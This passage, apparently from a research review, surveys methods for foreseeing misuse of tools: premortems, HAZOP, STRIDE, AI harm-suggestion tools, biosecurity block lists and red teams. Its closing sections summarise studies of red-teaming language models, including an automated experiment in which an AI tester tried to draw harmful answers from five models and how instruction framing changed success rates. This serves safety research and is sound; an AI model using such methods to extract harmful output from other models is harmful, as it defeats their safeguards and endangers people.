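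McDermott (2023) describes a conference class in which Klein demonstrated the problem. He let the audience read the workshop's agenda, then asked for questions or comments, and nobody spoke. McDermott had noticed oddities in the order of events but had explained them away. In a premortem with Klein two decades earlier, she had felt pressure to say something insightful to show that she belonged in the room. So social pressure remains in a premortem, but the exercise can make people want to find a flaw instead of hiding one.

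People speak less freely when they fear that their words will be repeated outside the group. Miller and Rosenblum (2017), writing for the Atlantic Council, an American policy institute, warn that news of a government premortem may leak to the press or Congress and weaken support for a strategy. Officials can also use the exercise to water down or delay a plan. Miller and Rosenblum therefore ran theirs quietly, with a trusted group and no written record. That may encourage candour, but it also makes it hard to check later whether the group acted on its findings.

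### The 30% figure

Much of the premortem's scientific reputation comes from one figure in Klein's account of a 1989 study by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington. Klein wrote that the study had found that prospective hindsight "increases the ability to correctly identify reasons for future outcomes by 30%".

Mitchell and colleagues found that people gave about 30% more reasons for an event when they imagined that it had certainly happened than when they considered that it might happen, as Collins explains in *The premortem*. They counted the reasons but did not assess their quality, so the study could not show that people were more often correct.

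EFCOG repeats the stronger claim, saying that "studies" have shown an increase of up to 30% in the ability to identify risks.

A longer list isn't necessarily more complete, as Bond and colleagues found when they gave business students category headings. If every extra reason were new and relevant, though, the engineer who named 6 of the 14 misuses she later accepted would name an average of 7.8, and her omission rate would fall from 57% to 44%. That improvement is worth a few minutes, but she would still miss about six of the 14.

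It is also unclear why people give more reasons in a premortem, because the leader changes two things at once. People usually discuss a possible event in the future, but in a premortem they discuss a certain event in the past. Researchers can separate the two changes by asking four versions of the question:

| | Looking forward | Looking back |
|---|---|---|
| **Uncertain** | Someone may misuse this next year. How? | Someone may have misused this last year. How? |
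| **Certain** | Someone will misuse this next year. How? | Someone misused this last year. How? |

Collins attributes the extra 30% to certainty, which is the difference between the rows. Looking back may have a different effect. *Temporal Perspective and Attributions* asked people to imagine themselves or somebody else succeeding or failing in the past, present or future. The causes people gave differed in how stable they were. A lack of talent, for example, is a more stable cause of failing an exam than a bad night's sleep. But the study measured eight kinds of explanation instead of counting how many reasons people could give, so its results don't show whether looking back brings more reasons to mind.

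The term "prospective hindsight" therefore probably emphasizes the wrong thing. A manager who finds it silly to pretend it is 2030 might get much of the benefit by saying, "Assume somebody will misuse this. How will they do it?"

### Confidence

Premortems are much more popular than the research on them justifies. In *Team Performance and Reducing Risk* (2018), Dickinson got 278,000 results from a Google search but found only five studies to describe.

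The most consistent finding is that premortems make people less confident in a plan. In 2010 Elizabeth Veinott, Klein and Sterling Wiggins had 178 university students assess a plan for a lockdown during an H1N1 flu outbreak. Some imagined that the plan had failed. Others listed its pros and cons, listed only its cons, wrote a critique or served as a control group. According to Collins, the premortem reduced confidence about twice as much as either kind of list. The researchers thought this was because the students treated the failure as certain and concentrated on reasons for it.

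When the students then suggested solutions, confidence rose most in the premortem group. These students may have had more confidence to regain. Writing down a solution may also be reassuring whether or not anyone carries it out, which would be a drawback for a team worried about misuse.

In *Premortem*, Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott found a similar drop in confidence among 53 students. They gave the students a university's plan to respond to a possible security breach by making everyone change their email password within five days. Students who imagined that the plan had failed lost more confidence than those who imagined that it had succeeded or did an unrelated task. In a second experiment, 43 students did a premortem either alone or in a group, and confidence did not differ significantly between the two conditions. With so few students, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference.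 Keysor and colleagues conclude that a small change in procedure improved idea generation, but they report ratings of confidence and understanding, not counts of ideas.

Lower confidence is an improvement only if people were too confident before, and nobody knows how well the lockdown plan would have worked. The students hadn't written either plan, so they had less reason to defend the plans than a team that had spent a year working on its own. Klein recommends premortems partly for people who are too invested in their projects, and these experiments provide little evidence about such people.

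The largest set of studies found an unwelcome side effect. Gandhi, Duke and Schweitzer, in *Problems with Premortems*, ran three studies and a small pilot with 2,345 people in total:

| What people did | Participants |
|---|---|
| Predicted basketball playoff results | 937 |
| Predicted fantasy football results | 708 |
| Set themselves a health goal | 615 |
| Solved anagrams | 85 |

In a study in the Academy of Management's 2022 proceedings, some people did a premortem, in which they imagined doing badly and gave at least two reasons why. Others imagined doing well, imagined the outcome without being told whether it was good or bad, or imagined nothing. The premortem lowered people's confidence, especially compared with imagining success. But people who did one were more likely to blame causes outside their control, such as luck or the weather. They were no more likely to take steps to improve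 their results, such as doing research or changing a prediction. The study has apparently not appeared in a journal since then.

Blaming luck is not always self-serving. A fan who predicts the result of a basketball game can't affect it, and a bad bounce may well be why she was wrong. The participants also worked alone on their own predictions and goals. Klein designed the exercise for teams, where somebody else might point out that the real problem was poor preparation. Still, the studies show that people can follow the instructions and feel humbled without changing anything.

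### Better ideas, or only more of them

The best evidence that premortems improve people's ideas comes from Gallop's dissertation, *How to Catch a Black Swan*, the results of which Gallop also published with two colleagues in 2016. It compared 51 people who used a premortem with 50 who used brainstorming, all experienced programme managers and engineers from government and the defence industry. Teams of four to six had 45 minutes to identify risks in a plan to modify a torpedo and to recommend changes to the plan. The torpedo exploded only when it hit something, and a new fuse would also set it off near a target.

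Senior faculty scored the results without knowing which method each team had used. A risk counted as good if it scored above 70 for both creativity and plausibility. The scenario came from a real case, so the panel could also see which teams had found the serious problems that people had missed at the time. The premortem teams found more good risks, proposed better changes and were more successful at finding the missed problems.

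This experiment is more useful than the ones on confidence because the judges had something like a list of right answers. But teammates hear each other's ideas, so the number of teams matters more than the number of people. With four to six people in a team, each method had only about 9 to 12 teams, and all the teams worked on the same torpedo.

Brainstorming may also be a weak comparison, because brainstormers don't have to assume that anything has gone wrong. In 2017, researchers at Michigan Technological University tried a tougher one, asking 72 people from university organisations to evaluate their own group's plan for an engineering task using either a premortem or a worst-case analysis. The two methods produced about the same number of reasons for failure and solutions. In a second experiment, 82 people evaluated a complicated plan that was new to them, and the premortem produced more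 reasons. Perhaps the premortem helps more with an unfamiliar plan, or perhaps one of the two results is a fluke. In both experiments the methods produced different kinds of reasons, so a team might get more from using both than from spending twice as long on either.

None of these experiments shows how much people still miss after a premortem, but records from Savannah River give some idea. EFCOG reviewed 39 premortems held there over nearly eight years, in which teams identified 1,232 risks. Each session took about three hours and produced between 11 and 60 risks, with an average of 32.

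After the premortem, the site's project teams usually review each element of a project, from design to construction and testing, for further risks. Of the 425 risks in the projects' official registers, 313 (74%) came from premortems and 112 (26%) from the later reviews. Major risks made up a similar share of both groups.

The 74% overstates the premortem's advantage because the premortem came first. A later review gets credit only for risks that are not already on the list. If the teams had done the reviews first, the premortem might have had the smaller share. EFCOG also says that other methods produce only a fraction as many risks, but it gives no figures for them. The 26% is more informative than this claim because it shows that experienced teams missed many risks that they later considered worth recording. EFCOG suggests that they found these risks later because they knew more about their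 projects by then, or because lists of topics made the reviews more focused.

This makes it hard to choose when to hold a premortem. EFCOG recommends holding one early, when people feel less guilty about pointing out risks because the criticism is less personal. But at that stage, a team doesn't know much about what it is building. Dickinson suggests repeating the exercise halfway through, when project teams tend to rethink how they work. The evidence for this "midmortem" is only feedback from 14 business students. The idea makes sense for a new tool, though, since its makers may not learn what it can do until they have a working version.

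### Whether anyone changes the plan

Teams sometimes act on what a premortem reveals. The Michigan researchers also divided 52 army cadets into teams for six field exercises with tight time limits. Half used a premortem, and the rest used the army's standard way of evaluating a plan. The premortem teams committed fewer fouls and were less fixated, and they took no longer to plan or carry out the exercises. Dickinson reports that Luth, Flinchbaugh and Crawford studied 187 undergraduates in six classes and found that teams using premortems took steps to improve their results.

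*Premortems in Game Development Teams* (Roose, Lehman and Veinott, 2023), a more recent study, reports less encouraging results. Ten teams with 68 members held premortems near the start of a year-long project to make a video game. The teams gave an average of 17.8 reasons for failure and 16.7 ways to prevent it. Many of the reasons were about complexity, such as having too many levels, but few teams made their games simpler. The study had no comparison group, so some teams might have planned even bigger games without the premortem.

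The cadets could easily change their plans, while the game designers would have had to cut levels they presumably wanted to make. A company that discovers a serious misuse of a finished product is in a similar position to the designers, with much more money at stake.

### A tool that worked

Nearly everyone in these studies was explaining why a plan had gone wrong, but when someone misuses a tool, the tool has usually worked. MegaSyn did what its operators asked on the night it generated toxic molecules. If Ekins and Urbina had held an ordinary premortem a year earlier, they would probably have talked about drugs that failed in trials and investors who lost patience.

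For a misuse premortem, the leader would have to announce a different disaster. The table shows some answers that staff at a voice-imitation software company might give to three announcements.

| What the leader announces | Likely answers |
|---|---|
| "The project has failed." | The voices sounded robotic, or a competitor was cheaper. |
| "The project has failed because attackers broke into our system." | Somebody stole a password, or we released an update without checking it. |
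| "The software works perfectly and sells well. Somebody has used it to do serious harm." | A fraudster impersonated a relative, or a stalker faked a message from a friend. |

In *Secure System?*, Faily, Parkin and Lyle (2012) proposed a version close to the second one. In their "security premortem", the team assumes that someone has exploited its system, then explains how. In their example, angry customers of an imaginary software platform have started to receive spam and phishing emails that get past their filters. The press reports it, and the project loses its partners and funding and has to stop. Participants write down possible causes and stick notes on the parts of the design that each cause involves.

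That is closer to misuse, but the project still fails, and the cause is a weakness in its security. An engineer could make the system much harder to break into without stopping a paying customer from using it for fraud. Some misuse does no damage to the company. A fraudster who buys a subscription adds to its revenue, so a team looking for reasons its project collapsed has little cause to think of him.

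Faily and colleagues sensibly advise choosing a scenario that is believable, serious enough to have sunk the project, and vague enough to have several possible causes. For misuse, the leader should also leave the harm vague. If she mentions a fraud, the team will probably think of more frauds, just as people who had heard about a bakery suggested other shops.

The leader of a premortem should say that someone caused the harm on purpose. Otherwise the team may describe accidents, like the developer who was used to thinking of users as careless but not as evil. She also needs to ask what the tool contributed, because Gandhi and colleagues found that premortems lead people to blame outside causes. In a misuse there is always someone else to blame, and blaming them may be correct, but it doesn't help the team decide what to change. The leader might say, "Our software works as we intended, and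 someone has deliberately used it to cause serious harm. What did they want, and what did our software make easier for them?"

Assuming that the harm has happened would also prevent one kind of false reassurance. Adamala thought that the immune system would find some way to detect a mirror cell. If someone had told her to assume that a patient was seriously ill from a mirror-cell infection, she would have had to ask how the immune system could have failed. She might not have known, but she would have had a good reason to call an immunologist. The danger in her case was accidental, but the same exercise could help a toolmaker who trusts an inadequate safeguard against misuse.

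A premortem can make a misuse seem more likely than it is, because people can explain almost anything if they have to, and they tend to think an event more likely once they have explained it. The makers of a calendar app, for example, could probably invent a story in which it brought down a government. A premortem should therefore produce candidates for somebody else to judge, as Gallop's panel did with the torpedo risks.

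No published study seems to have tested the third announcement on people who build tools. *Secure System?* is a proposal and reports no comparison with other methods. In a follow-up, *Evaluating the implications of attack and security patterns with premortems*, the same researchers combined premortems with standard descriptions of attacks and defences. Dickinson reports that people without a technical background could readily contribute to this. That is encouraging, but it doesn't show that they found misuses other methods would have missed.

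In the closest test, Trotman, Simnett and Khalifa (2009), in *Impact of the Type of Audit Team Discussions*, studied how 111 auditors from one of the four largest accounting firms thought of ways a client might have committed fraud. According to Dickinson, those who used a premortem thought of more and better possibilities than those who brainstormed. Fraud is deliberate, and a successful fraudster, like a successful misuser, gets what he wants, so premortems can apparently help people imagine what somebody else might do on purpose.

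But auditors have an easier task than toolmakers in some ways. Looking for fraud is part of their job, they have old cases to learn from, and the suspects work for another company. Chemists who try to imagine how someone could misuse their own program have none of these advantages, and if they find a way, they may have to change a product they are proud of.

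## Checklists, guide words and lists of dangerous categories

A premortem relies on what its participants can think of. With a checklist, they can also use the experience of its author, who has usually studied how similar things went wrong. Some checklists name specific hazards, such as "exposed wiring". Others give only broad words for where to look, such as "electricity". Specific items are easier to use, but a broad word can lead someone to a hazard the author never thought of, which matters more when a tool is new.

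### HAZOP and a water tank

Chemical engineers use broad prompts, called guide words, in a review known as HAZOP (hazard and operability study). A team divides a plant into small parts and writes down what each part should do. It then combines guide words, such as "no", "more", "less" and "reverse", with measurable quantities, such as flow, level and temperature. The team is looking for deviations from what the designers intended (Feltoe, 2013). For each believable deviation, the team asks what could cause it, what harm would follow and whether the existing safeguards are good enough.

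Take a water tank on the roof of a block of flats. A pump fills it from the mains, and a float switch turns the pump off when the tank is full. The designers want the tank to stay nearly full of clean, cool water.

| Guide word | Deviation | Possible cause | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No water enters the tank | The pump has failed | The taps run dry |
| More | The level is too high | The float switch sticks | Water floods the top flat |
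| Less | The level is too low | A pipe leaks | The taps only trickle |
| Reverse | Water flows back into the mains | A one-way valve fails | The neighbours get stale water |
| As well as | The tank contains more than water | The lid has blown off | Leaves and dead birds foul the supply |

A plumber might well think of the first three without help. She also knows that water can run backwards, but she normally has no reason to think about it until someone says "reverse".

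A hazard that isn't a deviation is harder to find this way. If the roof is too weak for a full tank, the ceiling may collapse while the flow, level and temperature are all correct. Elhosary (2024) notes that HAZOP teams can overlook hazards that match no guide word, and that they consider events one at a time. They might accept a stuck float switch because there is an overflow pipe, and a blocked overflow pipe because there is a float switch. Leveson (2026), in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, argues more broadly that HAZOP and similar methods rest on assumptions about what causes accidents, and that these assumptions are no longer complete now that computers do so much of the work.

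Misuse often involves no deviation either. To find a fraudster's use of voice-imitation software, a team would have to apply the guide words to the software's purpose or its customers instead of its performance. This might have worked for MegaSyn. Part of its purpose was to steer away from toxic molecules, and a team that applied "reverse" to that purpose would have come close to the misuse. That is easy to see in hindsight, but a team that tried seven guide words on a dozen purposes would have 84 combinations to discuss, most of which would make little sense.

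### How much these reviews miss

Caseley, Guerra and Froome (2006), in *Measuring Hazard Identification*, describe experiments by Suokas that scored HAZOP against two sets of hazards. The reviews found 89% of the known hazards of the kinds that HAZOP is supposed to look for, but only 71% of the hazards that appeared in accident reports. So a method can look better than it is if researchers test it only on the hazards it was designed to find. Experience did not always help, and in one case the most experienced analyst found the fewest hazards.

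Caseley and colleagues also compared two companies competing to supply the same equipment to the UK Ministry of Defence. Both used HAZOP, checklists and what they had learned from similar projects. Halfway through the assessment, one company had listed 45 hazards and the other 33, but only 22 were on both lists.

Biologists face a similar problem when they want to know how many fish are in a lake. They catch some, tag them, put them back, and see how many fish in a second catch have tags. Here, 22 of the second company's 33 hazards, or two-thirds, were also on the first company's list. If the first company had found two-thirds of all the hazards, then

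estimated total = 45 × 33 ÷ 22 = 67.5

which means that the companies had found about 67% and 49% of the total. By the end of the assessment they had 40 and 41 hazards, with 35 in common, and the same calculation gives each of them between 85% and 88%.

Some of that improvement may come from the matching, because a different auditor made the second comparison and had to judge whether differently worded hazards were the same. Real differences between the two designs also explain some of the disagreement between the lists. But each list omitted an ordinary hazard that the other included, excessive vibration in one case and inadequate ventilation in the other.

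The calculation assumes that the two teams worked independently and that all hazards are equally easy to find. Engineers with the same training probably overlook many of the same things. If so, the estimated total is too low, and both teams look more thorough than they are.

Studies that check, after an incident, whether the earlier review had predicted it give a bleaker figure. According to Park, Pasman and Rogers (2018), in *Does a HAZOP reveal to us all the hazards*, these studies commonly find that teams had identified only half of the important scenarios. That probably makes the reviews look worse than they are. Engineers usually act on the hazards a team identifies, so unnoticed hazards are overrepresented among those that cause incidents.

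### Energy sources on building sites

Construction workers have tried a simpler list of cues, which names kinds of energy with words such as "gravity", "motion", "electrical" and "chemical". The list is based on the idea that every safety hazard involves a possible release of energy. A bricklayer who thinks about gravity may look up and notice a loose plank. According to the Construction Industry Institute's *Strategies for Improving Hazard Recognition*, trainers taught the cues with an "energy disc".

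Albert, Hallowell and Kleiner (2014), in *Enhancing Construction Hazard Recognition and Communication with Energy-Based Cognitive Mnemonics*, tested the cues with six crews. Without training, the crews named an average of 38% of the hazards in a job before starting work. The researchers then began training different crews at different times and measured all of them throughout. If each crew improves only when its own training begins, a change in the weather or a new site rule is unlikely to be the cause.

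The training produced a gain of 31%. In *Measuring the effectiveness of pedagogical innovations using multiple baseline testing* (2013), Albert and Hallowell explain that this kind of figure is the increase, in percentage points, over the level projected from the crew's earlier trend. The average crew would therefore have gone from naming 38% of the hazards to roughly 69%, with about three in ten still unnamed.

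It isn't clear how much of the gain came from the cues, because the programme also included a new way of running and assessing safety meetings. Two groups of students who learned visual cues and memory aids gained 15 and 18 points. The meetings may explain some of the difference between the students' gains and the building crews' gain, though students and crews differ in other ways too.

Even so, the crews did much better than the business students, who wrote longer lists when given category headings but left out just as much. The crews had been trained to use their categories. They could also find most of their hazards by looking around the site, whereas someone thinking about the misuse of a new program has no site to inspect.

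Naming a category also doesn't guarantee that people will search it well. *Empirical measurement and improvement of hazard recognition skill* reports that, both before and after three kinds of training, workers were best at recognising hazards from gravity, motion, machinery and electricity, and worst at recognising temperature, chemical, radiation and biological hazards. Hazards in the second group are often harder to see, even when people have been told to look for them.

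### STRIDE

Software engineers have a list, STRIDE, that deals with deliberate attacks. Microsoft developed it, and the name comes from the initials of six kinds of threat. The examples here are for an online newspaper.

| Category | Example |
|---|---|
| Spoofing | Someone logs in as a journalist |
| Tampering | Someone alters a published article |
| Repudiation | An advertiser denies placing an order, and no record proves otherwise |
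| Information disclosure | Someone reads the subscribers' private details |
| Denial of service | Someone makes the site unavailable to readers |
| Elevation of privilege | A subscriber gains an editor's powers |

The engineers draw a diagram of the system's users, programs and data stores, and the connections between them. They note which of the six categories apply to each part. For each pairing of part and category, they consult a catalogue of more specific threats and decide which are real for their system.

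In *A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique*, Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen had 57 master's students in computer science use STRIDE on a newspaper system like this one. The students worked in teams, mostly of four. In the first two years the system had no security controls, and in the third it had controls on who could log in and what they could do.

| System | Teams | Share of threats found | Share of reported threats that were wrong |
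|---|---|---|---|
| Without security controls | 10 | 36% | 19% |
| With some security controls | 4 | 31% | 24% |

The students had the catalogue in front of them and did not have to rely on memory, yet they missed about two-thirds of the threats. The teams varied widely, from one that found 53 threats and missed 2 to one that found 8 and missed 52. Teams that spent longer did not reliably find more. Scandariato and colleagues had the impression that the number of possible threats had overwhelmed the students, since denial of service alone had 20 templates in the catalogue. People can end up skimming a list that long and missing threats that are on it.

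Most students rated the work as easy or of normal difficulty, and they didn't seem to realise how much they had missed. In the first two years, the teams that found the search for threats harder tended to find more of them.

The layout of the list may also matter. *A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants* (2022) describes earlier research that compared examining a system part by part with examining it interaction by interaction. The two methods differed in the share of threats people found, but not significantly in how many of their reported threats were correct.

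The researchers counted a threat as correct only if it matched something in STRIDE's catalogue. A student who thought of an original threat would have got no credit for it and could have lost marks for accuracy. Missing a threat that wasn't in the catalogue didn't count as overlooking one.

The study also had no comparison group, so it doesn't show how much the students would have missed without STRIDE. One small sign that it helped comes from the four teams in the third year, who wrote security requirements both before and after the exercise. The first time, they largely ignored how users would prove who they were, although the researchers had told them to address it. Afterwards they covered it in detail and often considered how customers could tell the real site from a fake, but by then they had also had many more hours to think.

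STRIDE's six categories describe attacks on a system, so they have the same gap as a security premortem. A team could apply all six perfectly and still miss the most obvious misuse of its product. For a voice-imitation company, "spoofing" would cover a thief who logs in as a customer, but not a customer who logs in to their own account and then impersonates a relative.

### Tools that suggest harms to AI designers

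Since 2023, several research groups have used language models to write the list of possible harms from a designer's description of a product. One such tool, *AHA!* ("Anticipating Harms of AI"), describes how a planned system might harm different groups of people (Buçinca, Pham and colleagues, 2023).

In *Farsight*, Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues (2024) tested whether such a tool teaches people anything they retain after closing it. Farsight works alongside the program in which a designer writes instructions for a language model. It shows news reports about related incidents, along with possible uses of the product, the people each use would affect and the harms they might suffer. The designer can edit these and add more. A simpler version, Farsight Lite, leaves out most of the interactive features.

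The 42 participants, all recruited at Google, first spent up to 10 minutes listing harms that an email summariser could cause, without help. They then used one of three aids to think about software that detects abusive language. The third aid was a guide that combined published questions about harm with a list of 20 harm categories. Finally, the participants listed harms that an article summariser could cause, again without help.

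| Aid used in the middle task | Average change in harms named without help |
|---|---|
| Farsight | +2.42 |
| Farsight Lite | +3.00 |
| Guide with questions and categories | −0.14 |

So after using the tool, people did better without it, at least later in the same session and on a product much like the first. Practice can't easily explain the gain, because people who used the guide practiced just as much. Three of the guide users named fewer harms the second time, and Wang and colleagues suspect the guide had tired them out.

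Seven raters with experience in responsible AI judged the extra harms to be no more likely or severe than the earlier ones. But the raters barely agreed with each other, so their ratings are weak evidence about quality.

Most participants began with ways the software could fail, such as writing a wrong summary. After using either version of Farsight, more of them considered what scammers or hackers might do with the software, and the effect was stronger than with the guide. Farsight's suggestions sometimes included misuse, such as a hate group using the abuse detector to find recruits. The table's totals combine misuse with errors, bias and everything else, so they don't show how many more misuses anyone named.

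A concrete story may work better than a category because people can picture what happens next. One participant read about the hate group and about moderators who used the same software, and realised that the moderators might get death threats. The guide's category "alienating social groups" seems unlikely to make anyone think of that risk.

The story has to seem relevant, though. Some people who saw a report about bias in emotion-detection software immediately asked whether their abuse detector might be biased too. Others ignored it, apparently because it concerned a different kind of software.

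Nahar, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model*, studied people who are harder to interest in responsible AI (RAI). They found that data scientists at one technology organisation largely ignored the forms for assessing harm. One developer said she would use them only if she had to, and one team filled them in after the work was done, to show clients that it had complied.

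The researchers then built a tool that writes surprising, specific stories about a person's own project. In one example, repair-scheduling software keeps postponing maintenance on a building's accessible lift because hardly anyone uses it, until a disabled employee is trapped inside for hours. The researchers tested the stories on 29 practitioners, most of whom were not enthusiasts for the subject. Those who read the surprising stories spent ten times as long identifying harms as those who read ordinary stories about harm, and they named five times as many new categories. But the exercise covered fairness issues, such as who gets resources and whom the software stereotypes. The researchers didn't ask participants about deliberate misuse, and participants had the stories in front of them while they worked.

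*RiskLens* (Tang, Zhang and Huang, 2026) presents the newest of these tools, which matches a product with past incidents from a collection of 2,034. The tool originally compared them on eight features, such as the type of technology, the setting and the intended users. When 21 people familiar with AI tried it, they considered a broader range of risks and made more use of past incidents to justify their judgements. These results show what people do with the tool, which is a less demanding standard than the one Wang and colleagues set.

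The participants also pointed out what was missing from the eight features, including existing safeguards and vulnerable groups, and Tang and colleagues added 13 more features in response. Most checklists give users no way to report what is missing, so an omission can go uncorrected for years.

### When the hazard isn't on the list

Boyarskaya and colleagues worry that checklists may limit what people imagine. Checklists tend to use general terms that ignore differences between technologies, and readers can't see the assumptions behind the choice of items. Earlier experiments give this worry some support. Seeing four sample aims seemed to make business students miss more of their own, and mechanics barely noticed when researchers removed half the branches from a diagram of car faults.

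One way round the problem is to list what people may do instead of what they may not. Boyarskaya and colleagues call the first an allow list and the second a block list. A company that permits only three uses of its software doesn't have to foresee every bad use. But it will turn away people with good uses it didn't think of, and a fraudster can always claim to be doing one of the three.

American oversight of dual-use biology has relied mainly on block lists. A federal policy from 2012 named 15 pathogens and toxins and seven kinds of experimental effect, such as making a disease spread more easily. Research was of concern if it involved at least one item from each list and could directly threaten public health or security. Under a companion policy from 2014, the scientist in charge had to notice that a project might qualify and refer it to a committee at the institution.

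Scientists can apply such a list quickly, and two of them will usually agree on whether an organism is on it. But nobody could have listed mirror bacteria, because nobody had made any. The lists also didn't cover MegaSyn, because it designed chemicals on a computer and the lists covered biological agents. A scientist whose project matches nothing on the list may reasonably take that as permission to stop thinking about misuse. Even with the lists, scientists still had to think of misuse themselves, because someone had to judge whether an experiment might have one of the seven effects.

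A new federal policy in 2024 lengthened both lists and still left the first assessment to scientists. In May 2025, just before the policy was due to take effect, an executive order required the White House science office to revise or replace it within 120 days. The order defines dangerous research as work on any infectious agent or toxin that could cause disease, if the work seeks or achieves at least one of seven outcomes. Because this definition doesn't name specific organisms, it handles unfamiliar ones better, but it still relies on a list of outcomes that someone has to foresee.

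The National Academies have proposed going further in the case of synthetic cells, which scientists build from molecular parts. Some are mixtures that cannot reproduce, while others contain a genome. Tucholski (2026), who works at the Academies and builds on one of their reports, argues that rules based on named organisms or DNA sequences are weak when applied to such cells. A cell built from scratch may not belong to any listed organism, and advances in making DNA keep expanding what scientists can build. Tucholski would have reviewers judge a cell by its properties, its intended use and where people will use it. He also objects to rigid categories that determine which institution reviews a project and at what stage, and suggests structured questions for weighing benefits alongside risks.

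Long before anyone was able to build a mirror bacterium, reviewers could have asked whether it could reproduce outside the laboratory and whether anything would eat it, infect it or recognise it as an invader. AI companies might need to ask similar questions, because their safety frameworks also rely on a few named categories of risk.

But judging an organism's properties is harder than checking whether it is on a list, which takes a minute. Adamala needed help from another field to judge whether the body would recognise a mirror cell.

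## Red teams and outside reviewers

An outside reviewer can help a team by knowing things it doesn't, by having the job of looking for harm, and by having no stake in the tool. A reviewer may have only one of these advantages, though people tend to expect all three from anyone called a red team or an independent expert. The table lists some people who might review a voice-imitation program.

| Reviewer | Different knowledge | Job of looking for misuse | No stake in the program |
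|---|---|---|---|
| Two of its engineers, told to think like criminals for a day | No | Yes | No |
| A former fraud investigator who now sells the program | Yes | No | No |
| An engineer at an unrelated company who tries it out of curiosity | No | No | Yes |
| A police fraud unit that agrees to look for misuse | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The engineers who play criminals gain no new knowledge from the role, but playing it can be enough if they already know what they need to know. Ekins and Urbina needed only a question, and so did half of the freelancers whose job description did not mention password security. But role-playing would not have taught Adamala immunology. Outsiders also need relevant knowledge, and the 2019 workshop on mirror life had ethicists but apparently no immunologist.

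A stake in the outcome can distort people's judgement without making them lie. An engineer who finds a serious misuse may delay a release that her colleagues have worked on for two years, so she has reason to hope that the misuse is far-fetched. Researchers applying for grants also have little incentive to mention harms because, as *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* points out, funders' criteria tend to focus on benefits. Outsiders can have a stake too. A firm that tests an AI company's newest model may want to be hired again, while a competitor may want the model to look dangerous.

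### Scientists from distant fields

Science contests provide good evidence for the value of knowledge from outside a field. Jeppesen and Lakhani (2010), in *Marginality and Problem-Solving Effectiveness in Broadcast Search*, studied 166 problems that 26 companies' research laboratories had failed to solve. The companies offered prizes for solutions through InnoCentive, a network of up to 80,000 scientists, and judged the entries without knowing who had sent them. The researchers surveyed the scientists who submitted solutions and found that the further a problem was from a scientist's own field, the more likely that scientist was to win. Women also did significantly better than men, and the researchers attribute this to women being further from the scientific establishment.

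Jeppesen and Lakhani think outsiders succeed because they picture a problem and search for its answer differently. In an example they borrow from geometry, a circle is easy to describe by distance from its centre but awkward with horizontal and vertical coordinates, and the reverse is true of a rectangle. Someone who knows only one system will find one of the shapes very hard to describe. They also mention a real case in which a company was stuck on a chemical engineering problem until a physicist solved it with principles from electromagnetism.

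This fits the experiments in which a familiar checkmate distracted strong chess players, since a physicist working on a chemistry problem has no favourite chemical method to distract her. However, the companies posted only problems that their own staff had failed to solve, so the obvious approaches had probably failed already. The contests therefore don't show that outsiders are better at solving problems in general. *Who Contributes Knowledge?* (2021) reports that studies of online innovation communities conflict on whether the most valuable ideas come from central members or from people at the margins.

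The contests also drew on a huge number of people, yet only 29.5% of the problems were solved (Lakhani, 2006, *Broadcast Search in Problem Solving*). The scientists chose which problems to attempt, so a biologist who entered a chemistry contest may already have had a promising idea. A company that asks one physicist to review its chemistry software can't expect the same benefit.

A bigger difference is that the companies knew they had a problem and could say what would count as a solution. A team that has never thought of misuse won't post a contest about it, so an outsider often has to raise the question as well as answer it. Even if the team did post a contest, it would have no clear way to tell when someone had found every possible misuse.

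### How a reviewer's background affects what they find

There is less direct evidence about how red-team members' backgrounds affect what they find. For *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 people who build or use sets of test prompts meant to draw harmful answers from language models. Their academic disciplines affected whether they saw the work as open exploration or as classification. Someone who mainly sorts answers into known categories seems less likely to notice a harm that has no category, but the researchers didn't count the harms that people from each discipline found. The interviewees also tended to think about risk without considering who uses a model, in what setting, and in what kind of conversation.

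A tester's knowledge also limits which harms she can recognise. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) labelled over a thousand answers from language models. They observed that a person who can program can tell whether code would work, but may accept an invented claim about an unfamiliar country's history.

Applicants for grants from Horizon 2020, the European Union's research programme from 2014 to 2020, filled in a checklist of ethics issues. At least two outside experts then usually screened the proposals in line for funding. Buljan, Pina and Marušić (2021), in *Ethics issues identified by applicants and ethics experts in Horizon 2020*, examined 4,936 proposals that the experts had approved conditionally. Using the checklist, the applicants had identified 8,002 issues in these proposals, while the experts identified 18,283.

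The applicants were better at spotting traditional concerns, such as experiments on people or animals, than issues involving work outside the EU or environmental safety. They were also poor at spotting military uses and misuse such as terrorism, though both groups seldom raised these.

These figures probably exaggerate how much applicants miss. Buljan and colleagues left out another 3,546 proposals that raised no issues or in which the applicants had already dealt with them adequately. They also treated the experts as correct by definition, so if an expert ticked too many boxes, the applicants looked careless. And the experts differed from the applicants in knowledge, role and stake, so the comparison can't show which of these explains the gap.

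### What testers are told to look for

Insiders on a red team have only the role to work with, so a lot depends on how it is described to them. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) studied this for tests of AI models in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*. They first reviewed 228 earlier exercises and methods, of which 38 used human testers and 190 were automated. The instructions varied in 13 ways, including length, how precisely they named a harm, and whether they gave examples or definitions. Some were simply to make the model behave badly, while others set out a detailed list of categories.

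The researchers then rewrote five real sets of instructions from companies and research organisations for three kinds of harm, at three levels of detail, which made 45 versions. An AI model acting as the tester produced 100 attempts from each version and tried them on five other models or copies of models, for 22,500 trials in all. Technical failures left 20,812 usable trials. Another AI model judged whether each answer was harmful. The table shows how often the attempts succeeded.

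| Harm named in the instructions | Very broad | Intermediate | Very specific |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm to people's autonomy | 19.2% | 18.9% | 15.3% |
| Physical harm | 14.6% | 13.1% | 12.5% |
| Psychological harm | 20.7% | 16.0% | 22.7% |
| All three | 18.3% | 16.1% | 17.3% |

Overall, very broad and very specific instructions produced more harmful answers than intermediate ones, but the very specific ones did better only for psychological harm. For the other two kinds of harm, harmful answers became less common as the instructions became more precise. Feffer and colleagues suggest that precise instructions help a tester focus, but can also narrow the search or direct it toward a harm that the model is well guarded against.

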